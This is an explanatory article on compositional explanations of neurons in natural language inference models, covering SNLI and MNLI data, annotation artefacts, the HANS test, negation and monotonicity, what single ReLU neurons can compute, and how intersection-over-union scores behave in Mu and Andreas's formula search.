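# Compositional structure in the neurons of natural language inference models

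## Natural language inference, its models and two meanings of "compositional"

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging what one sentence implies about another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Researchers have long used NLI to test language understanding, because choosing the right label seems to require knowing what the words mean and how grammar combines them.

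Neural networks now score well on NLI, but their scores don't show whether they build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. One way to investigate this is to work out what makes individual neurons active. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for an NLI network by matching each neuron with a logical formula over features of the two sentences. Understanding their results requires knowing how the data was created, since many of the neurons track accidental patterns in it. It also requires distinguishing two meanings of "compositional".

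### The task and its data

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions, without the photographs, and wrote three new ones for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

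- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The sentence about puppies is neutral because the premise does not say how old the dogs are or what they are after. The sentence about the couch contradicts the premise only if both describe the same animals at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions partly so that workers would assume this. Without that assumption, a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic could be two boats, and almost no pair would be a contradiction. The labels therefore record ordinary judgements about a shared scene, which are looser than formal proof, and people sometimes disagree. When four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels agreed in 58% of cases and at least three agreed in 98%.

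Captions use a narrow range of language and rarely mention past events, beliefs or what ought to happen. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, with about 433,000 pairs. It was collected in much the same way, but from ten genres of speech and writing, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so half of the test set tests models on unfamiliar kinds of text. ESIM, a strong model design at the time, scored 86.7% when trained and tested on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI.

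### The classifier and its neurons

Mu and Andreas examined a network trained on SNLI. Its design comes from *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (2016), and the network turns a pair of sentences into a label in four steps.

1. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a sentence word by word in both directions, turns the premise into a vector u of 512 numbers and the hypothesis into a vector v of the same size.
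2. The network joins u, v, their elementwise product and their difference u − v into one list of 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers.
3. Two layers of 1,024 neurons each process this list.
4. A final softmax layer turns the output of the second layer into three probabilities, one per label.

The LSTM encodes each sentence separately, so the model first combines the premise and hypothesis in step 2. The product and the difference make the two encodings easy to compare, since the difference is zero wherever they have the same value. Any feature that depends on both sentences, such as whether a word occurs in only one of them, must be computed in step 2 or in the two layers above it. A similar LSTM model tested by Williams and colleagues reached 81.5% on SNLI.

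A neuron in these layers computes a single number, its activation:

a = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the layer below, w is the list of the neuron's weights on them, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b. The "max" is a nonlinearity called ReLU, which turns every negative result into zero and so gives each neuron a natural off state. Mu and Andreas count a neuron as active on a sentence pair whenever its activation is above zero.

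Mu and Andreas studied the second of the two layers, where the neurons' effects are easy to read because only one more weighted sum lies between this layer and the output. Each neuron has one weight to entailment, one to neutral and one to contradiction. The score of a label is the sum of all activations times their weights to that label, plus a constant. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For example, the neuron they number 870 has weights of −0.046, −0.021 and 0.040, and its activations in their printed examples mostly lie between 27 and 32. At an activation of 30, it lowers the entailment score by 1.38 and the neutral score by 0.63, and raises the contradiction score by 1.2. Compared with the same neuron switched off, and everything else equal, this multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 13. A single neuron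 can therefore have a large effect, though hundreds of others feed into the same sums.

Later studies mostly use transformers, which handle the pair differently. A classifier based on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, takes both sentences as one sequence: an opening marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Twelve layers compute a vector for every token, and attention lets the vectors for hypothesis words draw on the premise from the first layer on. A small output layer predicts the label from the opening marker's vector, and fine-tuning on NLI pairs adjusts the whole network. A prompted language model needs no special output layer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, for example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ended each prompt by asking for a one-word answer, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and took the word with the highest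 log-probability as the prediction. Three of their four open-weight models scored about 89% on MNLI without fine-tuning for the task, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

### Why a high score can mislead

A system can get many of these labels right without looking at the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI, the figures were about 53% and 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural model, and found that using only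 the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

The likely cause is how people write when they have to produce hundreds of hypotheses. The quickest way to contradict a caption about somebody doing something is to write that nobody is doing it, or that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues measured how often such words occur with one label. "Nobody" went with contradiction in all 52 of its occurrences, and "sleeping" did in 88% of its 108. Entailed hypotheses favour generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues point out that both ideas appear in the example in the SNLI instructions, which probably suggested them to the workers. Patterns like these, which come from how people wrote the data and predict the label without any inference, are called annotation artefacts. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so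 the 67% must come from many small cues combined.

Trained models seem to rely partly on these giveaways. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. ESIM, which was given both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part. The gap is large, but 71% is still about twice what guessing would give, so the model was doing more than spotting giveaways. Reliance on giveaways doesn't explain the whole gap either, because "animal" really does follow from "dog", and some of the easy pairs may simply be easy.

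Another shortcut does use the premise, in a crude way. If most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, answer "entailment". Crowd workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the caption, so on ordinary data the rule works. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support this lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that go against it. They then built a test set, HANS, from pairs where the heuristic and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer, along with pairs where they give the right one. Their BERT model had scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, where coin-tossing gets 50%, it did this:

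| What the shortcut takes to follow from the premise | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
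| Any complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, BERT was never right. It probably didn't lack the capacity, since the same architecture scored close to 100% after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. When they left certain sentence types out of the extra training, BERT classified some of them correctly but got every passive wrong. What a network learns depends heavily on what its training data require, and MNLI had not required BERT to track who did what to whom.

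These numbers are old, but the problem remains. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, removed overlap and negation cues from sentence pairs and found that BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI still rely on them. On the full HANS dataset, the two models scored about 52% and 74%, respectively. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't help either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same sort of artefacts in their output.

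Current language models do better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from the test sentences, which should ruin the task. Systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset for which workers wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Yet all eight language models were right 93–98% of the time on 148 new pairs that kept their nouns but were written without the best-known cues. So they can draw the inference when those cues are missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that an MNLI score cannot distinguish a model that infers from one that uses cues, which is a fault of the benchmark more than of the model. Their new pairs are easy, and only one person checked most of them, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

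### Two meanings of "compositional"

If accuracy cannot settle how a model reaches its answers, looking inside is the obvious next move. Here the vocabulary becomes a trap.

Mu and Andreas call their explanations compositional because each one combines simple features with AND, OR and NOT. For example, if pre:man means "the premise contains the word man" and hyp:man means the same for the hypothesis, a neuron might be active on roughly those pairs that satisfy pre:man AND (NOT hyp:man). Mu and Andreas claim that a compound formula matches the neuron's behaviour better than any single feature does. This can be called *compositional description*. NOT in a formula marks the absence of a feature and is unrelated to negation in English. The presence of the English word "not" in the hypothesis is itself a feature, hyp:not.

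*Compositional inference* is a much stronger property of the whole model. A model has it if it computes the relation between two sentences from the relations between their parts, and does so systematically, using rules that hold regardless of the particular words. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, take the idea of systematicity from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that understanding "the puppy loves Sandy" is connected to understanding "Sandy loves the puppy". By that standard, the BERT model that failed every subject–object swap did badly.

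Natural logic gives a precise account of what compositional inference would involve. It works directly on sentences of ordinary language, without translating them into formal notation. It starts from relations between words, such as "dance" entailing "move" because whoever dances moves, and then works out how the surrounding context affects them. A plain affirmative statement preserves the direction of entailment, so "the children dance" entails "the children move". Negation reverses it, so "the children do not move" entails "the children do not dance", while "the children do not dance" leaves open whether they move.

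Let A ⊑ B mean that A entails B, and let f be a context with a gap in it. The context is upward monotone if f(A) ⊑ f(B) whenever A ⊑ B, and downward monotone if f(B) ⊑ f(A) whenever A ⊑ B. "Not", "no" and "without" create downward monotone contexts. Two reversals cancel, so "it is false that the children do not dance" entails "it is false that the children do not move". A few rules can therefore cover an unlimited number of sentences.

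For sentence pairs that differ in one word, Geiger and colleagues reduce this to a short procedure, on which they also built a dataset, MoNLI. The procedure finds the entailment relation between the two words, reverses it if "not" governs them, and returns the result. The reversal step makes the procedure systematic. A model could instead memorise the label for "dance" and "move", once with negation and once without, but it would fail when "flower" and "plant" first appeared under "not". A model that carries out the reversal needs only the information that flowers are plants to label that example correctly.

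A neuron can have a compositional description without any of this. Imagine a neuron that is active exactly when hyp:nobody AND (NOT pre:nobody) is true, and that has a large positive weight to contradiction. The formula describes the neuron perfectly, and it is a logical compound that compares the two sentences. But if the premise is "The room is empty" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the room", the neuron still raises the score for contradiction, even though the hypothesis follows from the premise, because it encodes an annotation artefact. Mu and Andreas found similar neurons.

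The features also limit what the formulas can show. They record which common words and parts of speech occur in each sentence, and how far the two sentences overlap. For the premise "The doctor paid the actor", they have the same values whether the hypothesis is that same sentence or "The actor paid the doctor", so no formula built from them, however long, can distinguish the entailed hypothesis from the other. The neuron might still respond differently to the two, since an LSTM takes in word order, but the formula would not show it. A model could also apply the reversal rule faithfully while spreading the relevant information over hundreds of neurons, none of which fits a simple formula.

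## What a single neuron can compute in principle

A single neuron can compute many of the formulas that researchers fit to neurons. The idea dates back to the first artificial neurons, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that treated a nerve cell as a piece of propositional logic. Setting the weights by hand shows how a neuron can, for example, detect that only the premise mentions a man. It also shows a limit that matters for negation, because a neuron can't work out from two yes-or-no inputs whether the premise and hypothesis match, with both negated or both affirmed.

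### OR, AND and AND NOT

Let p and q be two yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. A neuron multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant and is on if the result is above zero. Three choices of weights and constant give three logical operations:

| p | q | OR: p + q − 0.5 | AND: p + q − 1.5 | AND NOT: p − q − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5, off | −1.5, off | −0.5, off |
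| 1 | 0 | 0.5, on | −0.5, off | 0.5, on |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5, on | −0.5, off | −1.5, off |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5, on | 0.5, on | −0.5, off |

Each column matches its truth table. "p OR q" is true in the last three rows, "p AND q" only in the last, and "p AND NOT q" only in the second. The exact numbers don't matter much. Jurafsky and Martin use constants of 0 for OR and −1 for AND, and note that infinitely many other settings also work.

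With large enough weights, one neuron can compute a formula of any length, as long as the formula can be built by adding one feature at a time. If a neuron already computes some formula, a new feature r can override it when r's weight outweighs all the other terms combined. A large positive weight adds "OR r", and a large negative weight adds "AND NOT r". For example, p − q + 2r − 0.5 computes "(p AND NOT q) OR r", because the sum is at least 0.5 whenever r is present. A large positive weight can also add "AND r" if the constant is lowered by the same amount.

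Now let p be pre:man and q be hyp:man. The AND NOT neuron is then on when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't:

| Premise | Hypothesis | pre:man − hyp:man − 0.5 | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is playing a guitar | A woman is playing a guitar | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man is playing a guitar | A man is making music | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| A woman is playing a guitar | A man is playing a guitar | 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
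| A woman is playing a guitar | A person is making music | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The neuron is on only for the first pair, which is labeled contradiction. If the hypothesis of that pair becomes "A person is making music", the label changes to entailment, but both features keep their values and the activation is still 0.5. The formula Mu and Andreas found for neuron 870 also contains "pre:man AND NOT hyp:man".

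### Comparing two sentence vectors

The neurons in the network that Mu and Andreas studied receive the sentence vectors u (premise) and v (hypothesis), their difference, and their product, rather than ready-made features like pre:man. Suppose one position in a sentence vector is 1 if the sentence mentions a man and 0 if it doesn't. The same LSTM encodes both sentences, so this position means the same thing in u and v.

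At that position, the difference is 1 if only the premise mentions a man, −1 if only the hypothesis does, and 0 otherwise. A neuron can compute "in the premise but not in the hypothesis" from this single input, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −0.5. Changing the weight to −1 computes "in the hypothesis but not in the premise". The product is 1 only if both sentences mention a man, so it already encodes "in both".

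Yet a neuron could also compute either comparison from u and v alone, using the weights in the first table. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, point out that the difference adds nothing to what a network can represent. Any weight on u − v is equivalent to the same weight on u and its negative on v. They found that it helps anyway. With a convolutional sentence encoder, their SNLI test accuracy depended on what the classifier received:

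| Inputs to the classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product only | 72.5% |
| Difference only | 79.3% |
| u and v | 79.3% |
| u, v and product | 80.7% |
| u, v and difference | 81.6% |
| u, v, product and difference | 82.1% |

Since u and v already contain the difference, the gain from 79.3% to 81.6% must come from training. Mou and colleagues conclude that the optimisation runs differently even though the capacity is the same. The product does worst on its own, probably in part because swapping the premise and hypothesis doesn't change it, whereas entailment depends on their order.

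A trained encoder may well spread "mentions a man" over many positions, so that only a weighted sum of them recovers it. The difference u − v still works in this case, because taking the weighted sum of u − v gives the same result as subtracting the weighted sum of v from that of u. The elementwise product works less well, because multiplying the two weighted sums produces terms that pair each position in u with every position in v, and the elementwise product keeps only the terms that pair a position with itself.

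ESIM uses the same two operations to compare each word's vector with a matching vector from the other sentence. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) introduced ESIM with the expectation that this comparison would help capture relations such as contradiction. Adding a feedforward network to model further interactions between the vectors did not improve accuracy on held-out data.

### Polarity agreement

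The polarity of a sentence is whether it affirms or negates something. If a premise and hypothesis are otherwise identical, the premise entails the hypothesis when their polarities match and contradicts it when they differ. For example, "the children are dancing" contradicts "the children are not dancing". Let p be 1 if the premise is negated and 0 otherwise, and define q the same way for the hypothesis. A neuron that detects matching polarity should be on when p and q are equal and off otherwise. The opposite pattern, on when exactly one of them is 1, is called exclusive or (XOR).

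No single neuron that receives only p and q can compute either pattern. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this in 1969, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c did work for agreement. Then:

- neither negated, neuron on: c > 0
- both negated, neuron on: w₁ + w₂ + c > 0
- only the premise negated, neuron off: w₁ + c ≤ 0
- only the hypothesis negated, neuron off: w₂ + c ≤ 0

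Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist. Reversing the inequalities proves the same for XOR.

A single neuron with one input for negation in the premise and one for negation in the hypothesis cannot detect whether the two match, because each weight has a fixed sign. Negating the hypothesis should turn the neuron on if the premise is negated and off if it isn't, but a weight can only change the neuron's total input in one direction. If the four combinations are plotted as the corners of a square, the two "on" cases lie at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

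A single neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two features, all except XOR and its opposite. The share falls as features are added, and with four features a neuron can compute only 1,882 of 65,536 functions. A single neuron can compute any formula built by adding one feature at a time, but it can't compute polarity agreement from pre:not and hyp:not, so no such formula over those two features can express agreement. Mu and Andreas build their formulas this way, so their search could miss a neuron that tracked agreement perfectly.

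Two hidden neurons get round the problem. Jurafsky and Martin give a small network for XOR, and changing its output step turns it into a test for agreement:

| p | q | h₁ = max(0, p + q) | h₂ = max(0, p + q − 1) | Output: 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first hidden neuron counts the negated sentences, and the second computes whether both are negated. The two cases of disagreement have the same hidden values, (1, 0), so a single threshold can separate them from the other two cases. The neurons that Mu and Andreas examined sit above another hidden layer, so any one of them could in principle represent polarity agreement.

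The other solution is to multiply the two polarities. If an affirmed sentence is coded as +1 and a negated one as −1, the product is +1 when the polarities agree and −1 when they differ, so one neuron with a weight of 1 on the product can detect agreement. Changing the coding without adding the product wouldn't help, because a neuron can already get the same effect by adjusting its weights and constant. With the original 0 and 1 coding, 1 − p − q + 2pq works equally well. A neuron in the first layer receives u, v and their product, so it could compute agreement on its own, provided that the encoder stored polarity in a single position.

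The rule that "not" reverses entailment between words has the same structure with different inputs. Let the word relation be +1 if the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word, as "flowers" entails "plants", and −1 if the entailment runs the other way. Let negation be −1 if "not" governs both words and +1 if there is no "not". In MoNLI, the product of the two gives the label:

| Premise → hypothesis | Word relation | Negation | Product | Label |
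|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children are holding flowers → The children are holding plants | +1 | +1 | +1 | Entailment |
| The children are holding plants → The children are holding flowers | −1 | +1 | −1 | Neutral |
| The children are not holding flowers → The children are not holding plants | +1 | −1 | −1 | Neutral |
| The children are not holding plants → The children are not holding flowers | −1 | −1 | +1 | Entailment |

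The proof therefore applies here too, and a single neuron that receives only the word relation and the negation gets at most three of the four cases right. Polarity agreement does not help with these pairs, because the premise and hypothesis always agree in polarity. The model must instead combine negation with the relation between the words.

### From possible weights to trained ones

Hand-set weights prove that a network could compute something, but not that training would find those weights. The BERT model that Geiger and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on MoNLI pairs without "not" and 2.2% on pairs with it, about what a model would score if it ignored the negation. The model had the capacity to learn that negation reverses the direction of entailment, because further training on some of the negated pairs raised its score to 90.0% on others, whose substituted words had not appeared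 in that further training. SNLI contains little that would teach a model this reversal, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results, so perhaps few of those examples require the reversal.

A network also doesn't need a separate neuron for each formula. The 2,000 common words that Mu and Andreas use give 4,000 features, because each word can occur in either sentence, and these form about 8 million pairs. One neuron per AND would require about 8 million neurons, but their layer has 1,024. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that each neuron can help compute many ANDs if only a few features are present at a time. In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a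 constant of −1, so it is on whenever at least two features in its subset are present. The average activation of all the neurons that receive both A and B then approximates "A AND B". Other features also turn on some of these neurons, but too few to shift the average much.

In such a layer, the AND is easy to recover even though no single neuron represents it, and the best formula for any one neuron would be a long list of unrelated pairs. A poor fit between neurons and short formulas is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks a clean comparison between the sentences.

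The theorem is of little use for layers of realistic size, because the required number of neurons grows with the eighth power of a logarithm. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion. There is also a limit to how many ANDs can share the same neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider networks with a fixed number of layers and limited precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, with m neurons per layer the list can't be longer than roughly m²/log m, because the weights have to encode which ANDs are on it. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

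Whether a network learns to share neurons among features seems to depend on details of the setup. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of a larger set of features. When trained to minimize squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features.

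Finding an AND in a layer doesn't show that the network learned it. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, a weighted sum of its activations can recover any pairwise AND. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden activations, could therefore find "pre:man AND hyp:man" in an untrained network. Shi and colleagues conclude that showing a model relies on such a function requires evidence about what happens downstream.

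A formula can describe exactly when a neuron is on, but not how strongly it activates. The OR neuron in the first table has an activation of 0.5 for one feature and 1.5 for both, so its effect on the label scores triples when both are present. A neuron that computes 10p + q − 0.5 fits "p OR q" just as well, but its activation is 9.5 for p alone and 0.5 for q alone. An AND neuron can have the same activation whenever it is on, since max(0, p + q − 1) is always 0 or 1, but an OR neuron can't. If each feature alone gives an activation of 1, both together give 2 − c, where c is the constant. Since a positive c would turn the neuron on when neither feature is present, both together give at least 2.

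In image models, the formula that best fits a neuron depends on how strongly the neuron activates. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and fitted a formula to each range. One neuron matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. In the lowest range, 93% of the sampled neurons in a ReLU network got generic formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", the kind the method also produced for untrained networks. If weak activations are equally uninformative in NLI neurons, the formulas that Mu and Andreas fitted to all activations above zero must cover a lot of noise as well as the inputs that activate each neuron strongly.

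## How logical formulas are fitted to neurons, and what the score measures

Mu and Andreas find a neuron's formula by searching through combinations of simple features for one that is true on nearly the same sentence pairs that activate the neuron. They score the match by intersection over union (IoU), which depends partly on how often the neuron is active and how long the formula is allowed to be.

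### From single labels to formulas

The method builds on one for image models. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used photographs in which people had marked the pixels that show water, a bed and many other things. It counted a neuron as on wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values over the dataset. It then labeled the neuron with the single concept whose pixels overlapped most with those locations.

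A single concept can be too narrow to describe a neuron. For example, this method labels a neuron in one image classifier "bullring", with a score of 0.05, but Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. A formula with three concepts scored 0.12, and one with ten, which lists various pitches and courts but excludes football fields, scored 0.17.

### The search, step by step

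For NLI, the inputs are whole sentence pairs instead of pixels, and the search works like this:

1. Run the trained network on the roughly 10,000 pairs of the SNLI validation set and record which neurons of the second layer are on, meaning above zero, for each pair. Drop every neuron that is on for fewer than 500 pairs, which removes the many that hardly ever activate.
2. Build the atomic concepts. These are the 2,000 most common words and the standard part-of-speech tags, each once for the premise and once for the hypothesis. For example, hyp:NN means that the hypothesis contains a singular noun. Four more concepts record whether the word overlap between the sentences is above 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%.
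3. Score every concept against the neuron and keep the ten best.
4. Extend each of the ten with every concept in turn, using AND, OR or AND NOT. Score the results and again keep the ten best.
5. Repeat step 4 up to a maximum length, and return the formula with the highest score.

Another operator, NEIGHBORS, lets one concept cover a group of words. It takes the five words closest to a given word and joins them with OR, so NEIGHBORS(hyp:couch) is true if the hypothesis contains any of the five words nearest to "couch". It measures closeness with GloVe vectors, which place words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. Opposites can also occur in similar contexts, so the group may include them.

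The search keeps only the ten best formulas at each step, a method called beam search. Trying every formula would take far too long, because with 4,000 concepts and three ways to attach each one, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ formulas of five concepts, counting different orders separately. A beam of ten reduces this to about 120,000 candidates per step, but the search can't find a formula if its first two or three concepts score badly on their own.

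The overlap concepts differ slightly from the lexical overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues tested. Mu and Andreas divide the number of distinct words the sentences share by the number that occur in either. The premise "A man in a red hat is playing a guitar on the street" contains all four words of the hypothesis "A man is playing", but the two sentences together contain eleven distinct words, so the overlap is only 36%. A neuron that detected whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would match none of the four thresholds exactly.

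### A worked example

The score divides the number of pairs on which the neuron and the formula are both on by the number on which at least one of them is on:

IoU = (both on) / (both on + only the neuron on + only the formula on)

It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are never on together. Pairs on which both are off don't count. In this invented example, the neuron is on for four of ten pairs:

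| Premise → hypothesis | Neuron | pre:man | pre:man AND NOT hyp:man | (pre:man AND NOT hyp:man) OR hyp:eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is reading → A woman is reading | on | true | true | true |
| A man is cooking → A woman is asleep | on | true | true | true |
| A man plays a guitar → A girl plays a guitar | on | true | true | true |
| A girl is running → A girl is eating | on | false | false | true |
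| A man is singing → A man is making music | off | true | false | false |
| A man rides a bike → The man is outdoors | off | true | false | false |
| A man is walking a dog → An animal is outside | off | true | true | true |
| Two dogs are running → A man is swimming | off | false | false | false |
| A woman is painting → A woman is eating lunch | off | false | false | true |
| Children are dancing → Children are moving | off | false | false | false |
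| **IoU** | | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The NOT clause removes two false alarms (pairs where the formula is true but the neuron is off) without losing any hits. The OR clause then adds one hit and one false alarm, which still raises the score.

Whether a clause helps depends on the current IoU. An OR clause that adds h hits and f false alarms raises the IoU if h/f is greater than the current IoU. At 0.60, the clause must add more than three hits for every five false alarms. At 0.123, the score of neuron 870, one hit for every eight false alarms is enough. A NOT clause that removes h hits and f false alarms raises the IoU if h/f is below the current IoU. Adding alternatives with OR is therefore easier when the IoU is low, and trimming a broad formula with NOT is easier when it is high. The choice of operators partly reflects this arithmetic, so a string of NOT clauses doesn't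 by itself show that a neuron computes anything complex.

### Frequently active neurons get high scores cheaply

A formula that is true of every pair carries no information about a neuron, but it can still have a high IoU. Its IoU equals the neuron's firing rate, the share of pairs on which the neuron is on, because the intersection is those pairs and the union is the whole dataset. If a neuron is on for 60% of pairs, such a formula scores 0.60.

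*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is on for the three pets. The label "pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" has 0.67 and "cat" has 0.33. "Animal", which is true of all six pictures, has 0.5, so it scores higher than "cat" even though it doesn't distinguish between the pictures.

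More generally, suppose that a neuron is on for a fraction p of the pairs and a formula is true of a fraction q, and that the two are unrelated. Chance alone gives an IoU of about pq / (p + q − pq):

| Neuron on for | Formula true of | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 5% of pairs | 0.03 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.58 |

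The last row resembles neuron 473, whose IoU of 0.586 is one of the highest that Mu and Andreas print. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses that contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", so it is true of nearly every pair. Mu and Andreas list this neuron as one that their features don't explain well. When they allowed only one concept per neuron, the most frequent labels were pre:NN, for 17 neurons, and hyp:NN, for 14. Since almost any caption contains a noun, many of these labels probably just reflect how often the neurons are on.

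Neuron 870 has a much more informative formula but scores only 0.123. Its firing rate must be at least 5%, because Mu and Andreas dropped neurons below that. The rate is probably not much above 12%, because otherwise a formula true of nearly every pair would have scored higher and been chosen instead. At 5%, the actual formula would score about 2.5 times as high as an always-true one, and at 12% the two would nearly tie. Even then, the actual formula would be more informative, because a formula true of few pairs can reach that score only if it is really associated with the neuron. Reporting the firing rate beside each IoU would make such comparisons much easier.

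The image method largely avoids this problem. Every neuron is on for 0.5% of locations, so an always-true label scores 0.005 for each one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts a neuron as a concept detector if its IoU is above 0.04, eight times that baseline. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cutoff surprisingly low and objects that nobody explained it, although Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results don't depend on the exact value. The cutoff would be meaningless in the NLI study, because an always-true formula scores at least 0.05 for every neuron that Mu and Andreas kept.

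IoU is more dependable for comparing formulas for the same neuron than for comparing different neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct labels too narrow, for instance by randomly deleting half of the positive cases, and too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases, and IoU was one of only five that passed. The correlation coefficient also passed. It is close to zero when a neuron and a formula are unrelated, however often each is on, so it would be better than IoU for comparing different neurons.

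### Longer formulas always look better

Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best possible score, because every formula of up to three concepts is also a formula of up to five. The score found by an exact search, or by a beam search that keeps the best formula so far, therefore rises or stays the same whether or not the neuron combines concepts.

Mu and Andreas report that the average IoU in their image model rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, then levelled off. In the NLI model, it was still rising beyond thirty concepts. They take the increase as a sign that the formulas capture behaviour that single labels miss, which may well be true, but the increase alone isn't enough to establish it.

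*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) reports that in four image networks, formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single concepts for at least 99.8% of neurons. The paper also used a second score, which measures how often the neuron responds to the matching region in images that match the explanation. This score favoured the single concept for 38% to 56% of neurons, depending on the network. But scores that measure only how often a neuron responds to a concept tend to favour labels that are too narrow. In the pets example, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get the maximum score on a measure of this kind, because the neuron is on whenever any of them is present.

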